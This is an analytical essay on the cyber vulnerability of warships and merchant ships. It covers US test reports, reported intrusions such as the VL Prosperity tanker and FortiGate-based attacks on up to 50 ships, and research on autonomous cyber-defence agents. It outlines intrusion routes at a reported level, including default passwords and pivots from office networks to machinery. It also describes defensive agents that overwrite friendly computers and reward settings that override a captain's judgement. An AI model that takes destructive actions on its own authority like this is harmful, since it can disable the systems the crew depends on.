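The USS Freedom was the first of the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ships, small warships for coastal waters. In 2012 the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force had a red team, specialists who play the attacker, look for weaknesses in the ship's computer network. An unnamed government official told Bloomberg the following year that the team had found major deficiencies. *Cyber Vulnerabilities Found in U.S. Navy's Newest Warship* (Shalal-Esa, 2013) quoted an unnamed Navy official who said the problems were not severe enough to prevent the ship's eight-month deployment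 to Singapore.

Both officials may have been right, since a network can have serious flaws while the ship remains fit for a peacetime visit. The Pentagon classified its assessment, and neither the Navy nor DOT&E would tell Bloomberg whether the flaws could affect the ship's operations, so it is unclear whether the red team came close to accessing the controls for the guns or engines. The Navy said it was carrying out plans to reduce the risk. Later testing aboard a ship of the same type again found significant vulnerabilities, according to Inside Defense, and DOT&E's director urged the Navy to deal with them.

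DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, is the latest official account. Its entries for ships mostly record cyberattack tests that were too small, have not yet taken place or produced secret results.

Littoral Combat Ships come in two designs, and the assessment of the Freedom's design is classified. USS Canberra has the other design. According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a red-team test aboard Canberra was too narrow to determine whether the ship could keep working under cyberattack. The Navy's programme office has said it does not intend to run the full evaluation.

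The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford had a cyber test at a pier in March 2024. According to DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, the test included some of the ship's industrial control systems, which earlier tests tended to skip. The Navy tested the carrier's combat system separately, at a land site not accredited for cyber testing. The Navy believes it now has enough data, but DOT&E disagrees and wants a test at sea. A carrier at a pier is not operating its radars, aircraft and data links together as it would in a fight, so a pier test is a poor guide to the routes another ship might use to break in.

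The largest gap in the test findings is the Aegis combat system. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* states that there was too little data to assess how well Baseline 9 or Baseline 10, two generations of the Aegis software, would withstand a cyberattack. The Navy scheduled a cyber test of one Baseline 9 version for fiscal year 2026. It accepted its first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023 and expects to finish operational testing of that software in fiscal year 2028.

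The Navy has tested its Zumwalt-class destroyers more thoroughly. Defence Blog's *US Navy evaluates Zumwalt destroyer’s combat readiness* reports that tests between November 2022 and March 2023 covered the ship's networks and industrial control systems, and that DOT&E considered the tests adequate. DOT&E notes that the results are classified.

Without data, the public has no good reason to believe official assurances about Aegis, though the lack of data is not evidence that the system is easy to break into. Late testing is another problem. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), which covers operational tests of every kind, finds that they often come so late that sailors first discover a ship's limits in training or on its first deployment. The Navy plans to have more than half of its Columbia-class submarines under contract by the time it expects to finish initial testing of the first one. If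 testers find a serious flaw then, the Navy may have to fix it in many submarines.

The Navy also invites outsiders to attack ship equipment ashore. *Naval Surface Warfare Center, Port Hueneme Division's Cyber Red Team* (Carnicelli, 2021) describes HACKtheMACHINE, a four-day contest held in March 2021 and set aboard a fictional destroyer, the USS Ghost. In one part, 48 teams connected remotely to a test bed with a full set of bridge navigation equipment and an electronically controlled propulsion system. They had to break in and crash the tool that monitors the bridge for intrusions. A second defensive program, which the organisers did not describe to the teams, monitored the system for malicious activity and intervened when it detected any. Bao Huynh, who led the third-placed team, compared the task to avoiding a bank's cameras when black domes hide where they are pointing.

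A team had to achieve both objectives to finish in the top three, so presumably at least three of the 48 teams did. The contest shows that skilled people can get past an unfamiliar active defence within days. But the organisers connected the teams to the test bed, whereas an enemy ship would have to find its own connection to the target's computers.

### The case for doubt

A sceptic can accept these findings and still doubt that one warship will disable another through its computers. The ship's most important equipment may have no link to the internet, and DOT&E's 2023 assessments found that outer defences were effective at most of the commands and services it examined. An attacker can buy and practise on the navigation display of a merchant ship, such as one of the tankers in the intrusions reported in 2026, but a working copy of an enemy's combat system is much harder to get. Alain Deturche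 of Thales told European Security & Defence that a naval vessel combines so many kinds of technology, each with its own updates, that its owners find it difficult to keep an accurate map of its systems. An attacker would presumably find it harder still.

The sceptic's best argument is probably that an attacker cannot be sure what a cyberattack will do. In January 2025 the Navy simulated weapon damage aboard the Gerald R. Ford to see how the crew would recover. According to DOT&E, the trial revealed previously undetected dependencies between some of the carrier's vital systems. If the Navy did not know about these on its own ship, an enemy can hardly predict what shutting down one pump or one server will do. The target may carry on as before, or a backup may take over. The attacker also cannot see the result, and a captain who needs to know within a minute whether the other ship can still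 shoot will want to fire a missile as well.

Those who take the threat more seriously reply that warships are becoming less isolated every year and that much of their software is more ordinary than it looks. GAO notes that many weapon systems rely on commercial and open-source software and are exposed to any flaws it contains. These flaws can take a long time to fix. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months, and some deployed systems can be patched only at specific locations. In the meantime, attackers can read the public announcement of the flaw.

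An attacker can start before the day of the battle. DOT&E runs what it calls persistent cyber operations, in which red teams stay on military networks for much longer than the usual exercise of a week or two. The teams explore quietly, gain wider access and then hand it over to the team that plays the enemy in a later exercise. In the 2023 assessments, red teams that got past the outer defences were generally successful, and DOT&E considers it highly likely that a persistent adversary will get past any perimeter, given enough time.

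This reply is convincing on isolation and fairly convincing on rare equipment, at least if the attacker is a state with years to prepare. It is much weaker on effects. Hidden connections between a ship's systems might help an attacker by spreading a small failure, but he could not rely on this when planning a battle. The reply also implies that nearly all of the work would happen ashore in peacetime, so it supports the case for spies and hackers more than the case for a duel between two ships' computers.

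### One ship, ten ships and a shared flaw

Each additional step that can fail lowers an attack's chance of success. In a hypothetical attack, suppose the attacker has to find a way in, understand the equipment, have code that works on the version aboard, stay unnoticed until the right moment and then get the intended effect. If each step independently has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

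The result depends heavily on the probability assumed for each step. At 90% a step the attack succeeds 59% of the time, and at 50% only 3% of the time, so a modest disagreement between experts about each step becomes a large one about the whole attack. As with the events in *Ghost Fleet*, the steps are not really independent, since an attacker who has stolen the design will do better at several of them.

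Now suppose the enemy has ten ships, each with its own flaw, unrelated to the others. The attacker has about an 83% chance of failing against any one ship and about a 16% chance (0.83¹⁰) of failing against all ten, so the chance of disabling at least one is about 84%. If all ten ships share one flaw and one way in, such as a common software update, the attack works on every ship or on none, and the attacker has a 17% chance of disabling the whole force.

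In an intermediate case, the ships run the same software, but the attacker still has to get into each one separately. Understanding the equipment and writing the code then succeed or fail once for the whole fleet, while the other three steps succeed or fail ship by ship.

| Ten ships, invented odds | At least one disabled | Five or more disabled | All ten disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 84% | 2% | about 1 in 56 million |
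| Same flaw, separate ways in | 48% | 11% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Same flaw, same way in | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The attacker disables 1.7 ships on average in all three cases. A navy with varied ships will probably lose one or two, whereas a navy with identical ships will probably lose none but might lose all of them. The top row of the table overstates the attacker's chances, because ten separate flaws require ten research campaigns, while a shared flaw requires only one. Few countries have enough specialists for ten campaigns unless AI agents can do much of the work.

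Eckstein (2023), in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’*, described the US Navy's plans for an Integrated Combat System, a single suite of software that would run on any ship's hardware. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, said it would let a group of ships "operate as a single system". Their combat systems would jointly propose a course of action based on each ship's position and remaining ammunition. In February 2023 this was still a concept, and Pyle expected it to become a formal programme within two or three years. The business case was that the Navy could add new capabilities by uploading software, without expensive work on the hardware.

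The same uploads could deliver security corrections, and these might well be worth the added risk. In the invented example, suppose faster corrections halve the chance that the attacker's code works on the version aboard, from 70% to 35%. The chance of a successful attack then falls from 17% to about 8%, and the average loss from 1.7 ships to 0.8. But if the ships share both the flaw and the way in, there is still an 8% chance of losing all ten, which was practically impossible when their flaws were separate. An admiral can fight on after losing one ship in ten but not after losing all ten, so the chance of losing every ship matters as well as the average loss.

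The table suggests that how an attacker gets in deserves more attention than the software. Ten ships with identical programs are much less likely to fail together if an attacker has to enter each one separately. The Navy could help preserve that separation by updating a few ships first and watching for problems before it updates the rest. This would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a common system attractive, and it would not catch code that lies dormant until a battle.

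It could also keep some weapons that work without the common system. On the Gerald R. Ford, the search and tracking radar of the last-ditch gun operates on its own. DOT&E reports that on later carriers of the class, the Navy will connect it to the combat system and to the network that ships use to share radar data. The gun should then get earlier and better information about incoming threats, but it may also depend on the computers that an attacker would try to disable.

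## Cyberattacks and computer failures reported on ships at sea

A computer fault can disable a warship without an attack. In September 1997 the American cruiser USS Yorktown was off the coast of Virginia, running an experimental network that the Navy had installed so that a smaller crew could operate the ship. A crew member typed a zero into a field of a database program, and the program tried to divide by it. The error spread through the network until the consoles that controlled the engines stopped working. Government Computer News, a trade newspaper, reported in 1998 that the ship was unable to move for about two and three-quarter hours. A civilian engineer who worked on the Navy's automated controls said the ship had to be towed back to port, but the Navy denied this.

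The Yorktown incident is good evidence that bad data can disable a warship, but it does little to show that an enemy could do it. The sailor who entered the zero was aboard, had permission to use the program and had no idea what the zero would do. An intruder who entered the same zero would have got the same result, but would have needed a way into the system and would have had to know, as the Navy evidently did not, that this one field could bring down the engines.

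### The Behshad and an unnamed frigate

The American operation against the MV Behshad in early 2024 is the clearest reported case of a state hacking an opponent's ship during hostilities, but all public information about it comes from anonymous officials. NBC News broke the story in mid-February. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Carried Out Covert Cyberattack on Iranian Spy Ship*, three US officials told NBC about the operation, which had taken place more than a week earlier. Only one of them named the Behshad. The National Security Council referred NBC to the Pentagon, which declined to comment. The New York Times then confirmed the report, according to Just Security's *Key Questions in U.S. Cyber Attack on Iranian Spy Ship*.

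The Behshad is a converted freighter, officially a merchant vessel owned by an Iranian ship-management company. Analysts believe that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used it as a command post and that it identified targets for the Houthis. Iran says the ship's purpose was to deter pirates.

The officials said the attack was meant to stop the ship from passing on intelligence, but they did not say whether it worked. The Maritime Executive reports that Houthi attacks in the Gulf of Aden subsided in early February, about when the Behshad left for Djibouti. This lull doesn't show that the cyberattack worked, because the ship's departure alone might explain it, and so might the allied air strikes of 3 February, which hit dozens of Houthi targets. The ship's location at the time is also unclear. Just Security places the operation in the Red Sea, but The Maritime Executive says that the Behshad had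 moved to the Gulf of Aden a month before.

The claim about a frigate comes from *US Cyberattack Hit 2 Iranian Military Ships in Red Sea*, published on 17 February 2024 by VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster. A US official confirmed the attack on the Behshad to VOA. A separate "source with knowledge of the cyberattack" said that the United States had also targeted an Iranian frigate, which VOA noted NBC had not reported.

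The frigate would be the most important case because it was a warship. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, who named neither the ship nor the system attacked. The source said the frigate was "targeted", which is weaker than the "hit" in VOA's headline, and the attack may have failed completely. Neither outlet reported where the American operators were, so even if the attack succeeded, there is no reason to think it came from another ship.

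### Iranian merchant ships cut off from shore

In March 2025 a group of anti-Iranian hackers called Lab Dookhtegan, or "Sewn Lips", claimed to have cut the communications of 116 Iranian ships, 50 of them from the National Iranian Tanker Company and 66 from the state shipping line. TradeWinds reports that the group timed the operation to coincide with American attacks on the Houthis. It also reports that the shipbroker Clarksons lists 60 tankers under the tanker company's ownership, so the claim covers most of that company's fleet.

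The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Hackers Claim to Have Disabled Iranian Ship Communications* reported that nobody could independently verify the claim and that neither company had confirmed or denied it. Analysts at Cydome, which sells cybersecurity to shipping companies, also had no evidence of the attack but considered the group credible because of its record. They guessed that the group had used a search engine to find the ships' satellite terminals and logged in with default passwords.

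In August the group claimed a second attack, this time on 39 tankers and 25 cargo ships. It told Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, that it had got in through Fanava, the company that supplied the ships' satellite links (*Hackers disrupt communications of dozens of Iranian oil and cargo ships*, 2025). There was a little more evidence this time. *Lab Dookhtegan hacking group disrupts communications on dozens of Iranian ships* (Paganini, 2025) describes screenshots in which the group appeared to have full control of satellite terminals. SC Media's *Iranian shipping fleet compromised by Lab Dookhtegan hacking operation* adds that the hackers mapped the fleet's modems, shut down the communications software and overwrote parts of the terminals' storage, including the recovery data, which would make the damage last well beyond the attack. SC Media takes these details from the blog of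 Nariman Gharib, who also wrote that the group had been inside the network for five months. Screenshots can show that somebody reached a terminal, but not how many ships lost communications or for how long.

If the account is right, the attackers reached all the ships through one supplier ashore, so a single breach could disable the whole fleet. The attack took months to prepare, and the attackers could then choose when to carry it out.

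A ship without its satellite link still has its radar, engines and short-range radio. The main loss is contact with its owners and with ports. The effect of the attack was therefore more limited than some reports imply, including Paganini's, which described the ships as "blind". Losing contact would be a serious nuisance for a tanker evading sanctions and might be much worse for a warship expecting orders or a warning.

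### Warships that were somewhere else

Most large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio that broadcasts the ship's name, position and course. Receivers ashore pass these broadcasts to public tracking websites. In June 2021 those websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and sailing almost to Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in Crimea. Webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at their berths. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst of ship-tracking data, later found false tracks for about a hundred warships dating back to August 2020, but nobody has established who made them.

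Nothing aboard the ships changed in these incidents, although they often appear in lists of cyberattacks on navies. A forger can send invented messages to a tracking website over the internet without transmitting anything near the ship. The messages deceive people watching the map, and the danger is political because a false track could be a pretext for accusing a navy of an incursion. Days after its faked voyage, the Defender actually sailed close to Crimea, and Russia said that it had fired warning shots.

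*Cyber interference against vessels in the Persian Gulf and Gulf of Oman*, from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, covers incidents between May and July 2019 involving American and British commercial and Coast Guard ships. Somebody interfered with the ships' satellite navigation, AIS and bridge-to-bridge radio. The US Maritime Administration said that Iran and its proxies were involved in some of the incidents, but CCDCOE lists the suspect as unknown. Such interference usually requires a transmitter within range, which a ship could carry, but because it is spoofing, it would leave no hostile code behind.

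### The VL Prosperity

The most serious reported intrusion involved the VL Prosperity, a Liberian-flagged supertanker 333 metres long. On 1 August 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, it left the Sidi Kerir terminal in Egypt for Galveston, Texas, with about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil.

The first public account came from Iran's Mehr News Agency. *US-bound oil tanker targeted in cyberattack*, published on 20 August, says hackers attacked the ship in the Strait of Gibraltar on 7 August and cut its communications for 30 hours. Citing an unnamed crew member, it says the hackers also got into the engine-room systems, reduced the flow of cooling water, increased the engine's speed and disabled the "fuel and engine-oil tank".

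The next day, a team from the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded the tanker in the Gulf of Mexico and stayed for four days. The Coast Guard said nothing publicly until 15 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the attack. Its statement, reported in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* (Greig, 2026), said that there had been indications of a compromised network but that there were "currently" no reports of operational disruption, instability or danger to the crew. The FBI later confirmed a second boarding, on 24 August. The Coast Guard mentioned only the first, and neither agency explained the difference, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard boards US-bound vessels apparently compromised by hackers, officials say* (2026).

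Rear Admiral Amy Grable, who leads the Coast Guard's Cyber Command, says in CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks* that the team found "malicious cyber activity" but no evidence that the ship had become unsafe to navigate. In October, unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that investigators had found evidence that hackers had temporarily accessed the propulsion system. The officials did not know how long the hackers had been in the system or what they could have controlled.

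These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hackers can get into a propulsion system without changing anything, so Bloomberg's officials and the Coast Guard could both be right. Grable was describing the ship's condition when her team arrived, two weeks after the date Mehr gives, so her remark doesn't rule out brief engine trouble off Gibraltar. The remaining conflict is that Mehr's crew member described a serious disruption, while two agencies say they have no reports of any.

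The loss of communications is fairly well supported, because Bloomberg also reports it. Anonymous American sources support the claim of access to the propulsion system, but Bloomberg places it on the approach to Texas, across the Atlantic from Gibraltar. There may have been two episodes, or the wording may just be loose. Only the unnamed sailor reports interference with the engine.

Rob Lee, who runs the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, told CBS News that Mehr's technical details were "spot on". That makes the story plausible, but anyone familiar with tankers could have invented equally good details. US officials also told CBS News that the ship slowed down near Gibraltar around the time of the attack. Engine trouble could explain this, but so could a cautious captain who had lost contact with the shore. Mehr deserves some credit for reporting an intrusion nearly four weeks before the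 Coast Guard acknowledged it, but it also had a strong motive to exaggerate the attack. Four days after Mehr's report, another Iranian agency, Tasnim, published an article about whether cannons would give way to codes, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack*.

Some later coverage misreported the sources of these claims. The FBI did not confirm that the hackers put the engines into overdrive, although the headline of TechRadar's *FBI confirms two Texas-bound oil tankers hit by hackers who disabled coms* says it did. The article itself attributes the claim to Mehr. Bloomberg's report contradicts the statement in The Maritime Executive's opinion article *The VL Prosperity Breach* that only Iranian state media claimed the attackers had reached the propulsion.

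### Up to 50 ships

The second ship boarded in August was the Kohaku, a 227-metre gas tanker on its way to Texas to load. A third, the Vivit Africa, was taking American liquefied natural gas to Italy. According to The Maritime Executive, separate reports alleged that a cyberattack on 9 September had disrupted the ship's navigation, communications and cargo systems. Anews' *US probes possible Iran links to cyberattacks targeting dozens of ships* (2026) cites tracking data from The Wall Street Journal in which the ship moved irregularly as it neared the Italian coast. A hacked navigation system, false position signals, bad weather or a wait for a berth could each cause such movements. The ship's managers did not answer questions, according to TechRadar's *Cyberattacks against tankers are on the rise*.

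By September, US agencies were following threats to nearly 20 ships. On 23 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had attacked as many as 50 ships, some in Europe and Asia. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its story on gCaptain, *U.S. Probes Suspected Iranian Cyberattacks on Up to 50 Ships, WSJ Reports* (2026). NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* then gave the same figure, citing three sources of its own: a US official, a former military cyber operator and an industry executive briefed on the attacks. All three may have relied on the same intelligence, and the official would not say how the government knew.

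The official told NPR that the hackers got in through known flaws in FortiGate devices, made by Fortinet, which manage firewalls and remote connections on many merchant ships. The U.S. Coast Guard and FBI, in *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026), had warned shipowners about the same devices on 4 September and cited an estimate that passwords for 74,000 of them had leaked. The official said the hackers then moved from the ships' office computers to the OT that runs the machinery, where they "could have impacted" propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo, but gave no example of their doing so. Crews mostly noticed trouble with email and logins and, in at least one case, a long communications blackout. Some crews may have noticed nothing, according to Gulf News' *Cyber threats targeting 50 ships spark fears of escalating US-Iran conflict*.

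So the figure of 50 probably counts ships with signs of an intruder somewhere in their networks, whether or not the intruder disrupted anything. A Trump administration official told the Journal about four incidents, which he called minor disruptions without significant consequences. Both accounts could be accurate, since one man may be counting break-ins and the official only those that caused disruptions.

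Experts disagree about how much worse it could have been. Grable told CBS News that moving from a ship's network to its machinery was "not necessarily that sophisticated", and Lee thought an attacker could realistically run a ship aground. Quinton DuBose, a former Coast Guard cyber official, doubted anybody could simply take control of such a complicated vessel, and expected attackers to disrupt a few systems until it became unsafe. The shipping analyst Lars Jensen told the Journal that scenarios such as steering a ship into a bridge were unrealistic because crews have manual controls. Those controls are a strong safeguard when the crew has time to notice the problem and someone is near the right valve, but a weaker one in a narrow channel, where a supertanker could run aground within three minutes of losing rudder control.

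The attackers have not been publicly identified. The Coast Guard has blamed "foreign cyber actors", and its joint alert with the FBI attributes the attacks on FortiGate devices to "nation-state threat actors" without naming a country. The Journal's sources consider Iran a primary suspect and Russia a possible one. The administration official said investigators had found no evidence that Iran was responsible, according to The Times of Israel's *US said investigating Iran as prime suspect in fresh cyberattacks on ships*.

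Iran has a motive, and its Revolutionary Guards have apparently considered something similar. Sky News reported in July 2021, according to a timeline by the United States Institute of Peace, that the Guards had researched how to sink cargo ships by hacking the pumps that fill their ballast tanks. Some of the threats to ships were in Farsi, and two officers on a gas carrier received phone messages that read "Traitor ships will burn in hell." But a ransom note to the VL Prosperity appeared on a Russian-language Telegram channel, and anyone can write a threat in any language. Nobody has shown that the people who sent the messages also carried out the break-ins.

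### Missiles and intrusions in the same war

Both sides in the war with Iran had good reasons to use whatever they had against each other's ships, but they visibly used only explosives. Wirtz, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security in September 2026, says over 60 ships were physically struck in the first 11 days. The Wall Street Journal's *At least 67 ships have been attacked or boarded* (2026) counted 67 ships and 17 dead seafarers by the end of July. The two totals are too close, over such different periods, to cover the same kind of ship, and the Journal's probably covers merchant shipping.

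US Central Command said that in early September the Revolutionary Guards fired two ballistic missiles at an American aircraft carrier and a destroyer, and that both ships escaped. The Americans struck three Iranian tankers in response, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran trade attacks on ships as fighting flares up again* (2026). No report has emerged of a warship losing its weapons, sensors or engines to a cyberattack during this war. The intrusions from August to November all involved merchant ships, and no reports attribute deaths to them.

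On 8 May, according to PBS's *U.S. military hits 3 Iranian oil tankers*, US forces fired precision munitions into the smokestacks of two empty Iranian tankers. The Navy would have had an obvious reason to try shutting down the engines over a network instead if it could, and the Iranian merchant fleet's computers had apparently been very vulnerable to hackers the year before. It may have had no way into those particular ships, or it may have saved its access for something more important or preferred damage it could see from the air. Its choice of munitions is therefore only weak evidence that it could not have used a cyberattack.

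### What kind of attack each case was

| Case | Ship | What was affected | Where the attack came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Yorktown, 1997 | Warship | Engines, for under three hours | No attacker |
| False tracks, 2020–21 | Warships | Nothing aboard | Unknown, possibly the internet |
| MV Behshad, 2024 | Spy ship with merchant registration | Communications were the target; result secret | Not disclosed |
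| Iranian frigate, 2024 | Warship | Not disclosed; one anonymous source | Not disclosed |
| Iranian merchant fleet, 2025 | Merchant | Satellite communications, by the hackers' account | A supplier ashore, by the hackers' account |
| VL Prosperity, 2026 | Merchant | Communications; access to propulsion; engine interference disputed | Not disclosed |
| Up to 50 ships, 2026 | Merchant | Mostly email and logins; possible access to machinery | Internet-facing devices |

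Communications fail far more often than machinery in these cases, probably because the satellite link connects a ship to the outside world. The Yorktown is the only ship whose engines are known to have stopped. The attackers whose route is known got in through the internet or a company ashore, and nothing suggests that being on a ship would have helped them.

A boarding may be the closest thing to a cyber operation launched from one ship against another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* describes "Cyber Control Teams" that the Coast Guard sends with its armed boarding parties against dark-fleet vessels, tankers that hide their movements to evade sanctions. Boarding gives these teams physical access to the vessel, which software on another ship could not provide.

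No public evidence shows that AI carried out any of these attacks. Cydome's analysts thought that reaching 116 ships at once would have required a high degree of automation, but an ordinary script can send the same command to 116 terminals. AI could well have helped in 2026. Grable said it was shortening the time defenders have to act, and Lee said it was very good at getting past the single firewall on which many ships depend. One documented case of AI-assisted hacking involved the same make of device. NopalCyber's *AI-Augmented Credential Abuse Campaign Targets Internet-Exposed Fortinet FortiGate Management Interfaces* (2026) reports Amazon's finding that a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries within about six weeks. He exploited weak passwords, not software flaws. Nothing links him to the tankers, and he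 succeeded by trying a simple method on a great many devices, which is quite different from defeating one well-defended warship.

None of these cases shows one warship disabling another through its computers. The attack on the frigate comes closest, but the public does not know whether it worked or where it came from.

Secrecy makes this absence less informative than it would be for missiles. A missile hit leaves smoke and wreckage and is often visible in satellite pictures. After a successful cyberattack, both sides have reason to keep quiet, because the attacker wants to use the method again and the victim doesn't want to advertise a weakness. NPR quotes a former Navy official who said that "we had been tracking the possibility" of taking control of OT on Navy and merchant ships "for a long time". The official did not say whether anyone had ever done it to a Navy ship. Secrecy can also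 hide failed attacks, which may be much more common than successful ones. The victim may not even know that it was attacked. If the Yorktown's engines had stopped off an enemy coast, its crew would have had to work out whether someone had typed a zero or hacked the ship, and the Navy could have announced a breakdown in either case.

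## Experiments with software that attacks and defends networks by itself

A crew that can't tell a breakdown from an attack will struggle to drive out an intruder, particularly if the enemy is also jamming the crew's calls for help. In 2016 a NATO research group began designing a software agent for this situation. It published a first design in March 2018 and a fuller one, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues), in September 2019. The agent is the closest real design to EDI, the cyberwarfare AI in *Mass Effect 2*, although it covers only the defensive half of EDI's job and does not attack enemy computers. It may delete or quarantine software on the computer it runs on and, in exceptional cases, copy itself to another friendly computer.

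### A defender that lives aboard

Kott and colleagues assume that the enemy has, or may have, compromised at least one computer on a single vehicle, vessel or drone. A company would normally send data to specialists at a central site, who would analyse it and direct the response. On a battlefield, jamming or radio silence may cut that link. The people aboard probably lack the skill or time to do the work themselves, and some platforms have nobody aboard. This reasoning is very strong for an uncrewed boat but weaker for a large warship, which could carry a few specialists, though they might still be too slow.

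The agent works in a loop. It collects readings from the computers and networks it protects and compares them with learned patterns to judge whether something is wrong. If so, it draws up possible responses from a stored repertoire. In a separate step, it compares these with its goals and the state of the equipment, drops those that do not fit, and adds precautions. As it carries out the plan, it checks whether each action worked and what else changed, and revises the plan if necessary. Finally, it learns from the result.

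In the design's worked example, malware crosses from an infected maintenance machine to a parked military vehicle and searches the vehicle's network for the system that handles orders and reports. An agent notices the search and alerts agents on the other computers. The malware still gets into that system and changes a settings file, which a second agent detects because no maintenance is due. When the malware tries the radio, a third agent has already locked the radio's settings. The agents then isolate their systems, and the maintenance team finds the malware. The agents can do this because the vehicle is parked, but a ship under way might need the systems that they cut off.

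An appendix describes a fictional 28 seconds in the operation of an agent called Blue-17, with timings that are only illustrative. The agent detects malware almost at once, requests advice from its headquarters and then from two neighbouring agents, and waits about ten seconds without receiving a reply. It then diverts the malware's communications to a decoy. One neighbour's reply arrives late with an invalid signature, so Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has compromised this neighbour and overwrites it with a copy of itself. If the enemy had compromised Blue-17 instead, the same authority to overwrite its neighbours could help the malware spread through the force.

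The designers openly accept that an agent might "break" a friendly computer or delete important data, and weigh this against the deaths an unchecked attack could cause. Navies have had little chance to find out whether this trade-off is worthwhile. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, reported that despite years of research, autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice".

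### How software learns to defend a ship

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which software, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high score. For example, an agent might guard a ship whose propulsion controller may be infected. The **state** is the situation at a given moment, including whether the controller is infected and whether the ship is in open water. The agent usually has only partial information about the state, which it gets from alerts. Its **actions** might be to wait, to isolate the controller or to restore it. After each action it receives a **reward**, a positive or negative number. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy over thousands of simulated attacks to increase the total reward.

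The total usually gives less weight to rewards that come later:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about a third of its full value.

On a ship, isolating the controller also stops the engines. In an invented example, isolating and restoring it takes ten minutes, during which the ship has no propulsion. If the agent waits ten minutes before acting, there is a 30% chance that the infection spreads to the rest of the ship's machinery, which would lose the agent 100 points. For simplicity, later points count as much as immediate ones.

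In open water, the agent loses 1 point for each minute the ship is without propulsion. It would lose 10 points by isolating the controller at once and an average of 37 by waiting first (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10), so it should isolate the controller immediately. If the ship is instead in a narrow channel that it will leave in ten minutes, and the agent loses 5 points for each minute adrift there, isolating at once would lose 50 points. Waiting would still lose an average of 37, so the agent should keep the infected controller running until the ship leaves the channel.

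If the designer had set the penalty for drifting in the channel at 3 points a minute, isolating at once would carry a penalty of 30, and the agent would stop the engines there. By choosing between 3 and 5, the designer makes a decision that would normally be the captain's. False alarms also affect what the agent should do. If only one alarm in four is real, and a ten-minute wait shows which, the average penalty for waiting is about 9 points. That is slightly less than the 10 for isolating at once, so the agent should wait even in open water.

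### A simulated ship

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024), Wilson, Menzies and colleagues trained agents on a similar problem for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Their simulator, IPMSRL, represents a simplified platform management system, the network that controls a ship's machinery. Malware can infect its consoles, control panels, controllers and switches, and from there reach the propulsion or the chilled-water plants.

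The attacker starts at one point in the network and works through twelve stages, from first access to physical damage, while spreading to neighbouring equipment. Every infected device then acts independently, so defenders who respond slowly soon have little chance of stopping the attack. Two defending agents can contain a device, which stops the infection from spreading but puts the device out of service. They can also clean it, return it to service or wait. They win if they clear the infection and have everything working again within 50 steps. They lose if the infection reaches the critical equipment, and any other result is a draw.

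The study compared two ways of training the pair. In both, each agent has its own policy, and a second neural network, called a critic, estimates how promising a situation is. On a scale where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, agents with separate critics scored 0.966 after a million training steps. Agents that shared a critic reached 1 after 800,000 steps, probably because the shared critic helped them learn to cooperate. A million steps took about an hour on one computer with one graphics card.

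Wilson and colleagues then made the alerts unreliable. They report that the agents won over 99.5% of runs when 90% of alerts got through, and over 97.5% when 75% did. They use the average score as the win rate, which slightly overstates it because a draw earns half a point. The table gives the range of win rates that would produce each score.

| Alerts that get through | Average score | Possible win rate | Average length of a run |
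|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9995 | at least 99.9% | 3.3 steps |
| 90% | 0.996 | 99.2–99.6% | 3.9 steps |
| 75% | 0.977 | 95.4–97.7% | 5.8 steps |
| 50% | 0.791 | 58–79% | 23.0 steps |
| 25% | 0.546 | 9–55% | 43.5 steps |

The agents cope well when a few alerts are missing, but badly when many are. With no alerts at all, nearly every run ended in a draw. The agents may have achieved these draws by keeping devices out of service, which would hold back the attacker but leave the crew without those controls.

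The share of alerts that would get through on a real ship is therefore crucial. Oesch and colleagues chose detection rates that they considered realistic for a simulated office network: 50% when an attacker adds a user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. These rates may not apply to ship machinery, but 75% looks optimistic in comparison. The maritime study also tested only missing alerts, while a real crew would get false ones as well.

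### A real vehicle

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has tried its agents on real military equipment. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) used a THeMIS, an uncrewed tracked vehicle that Ukraine has received for evacuating casualties and clearing routes. The agent had to get the vehicle to a given location on time while a simulated attacker switched components such as the brake and the generator on or off.

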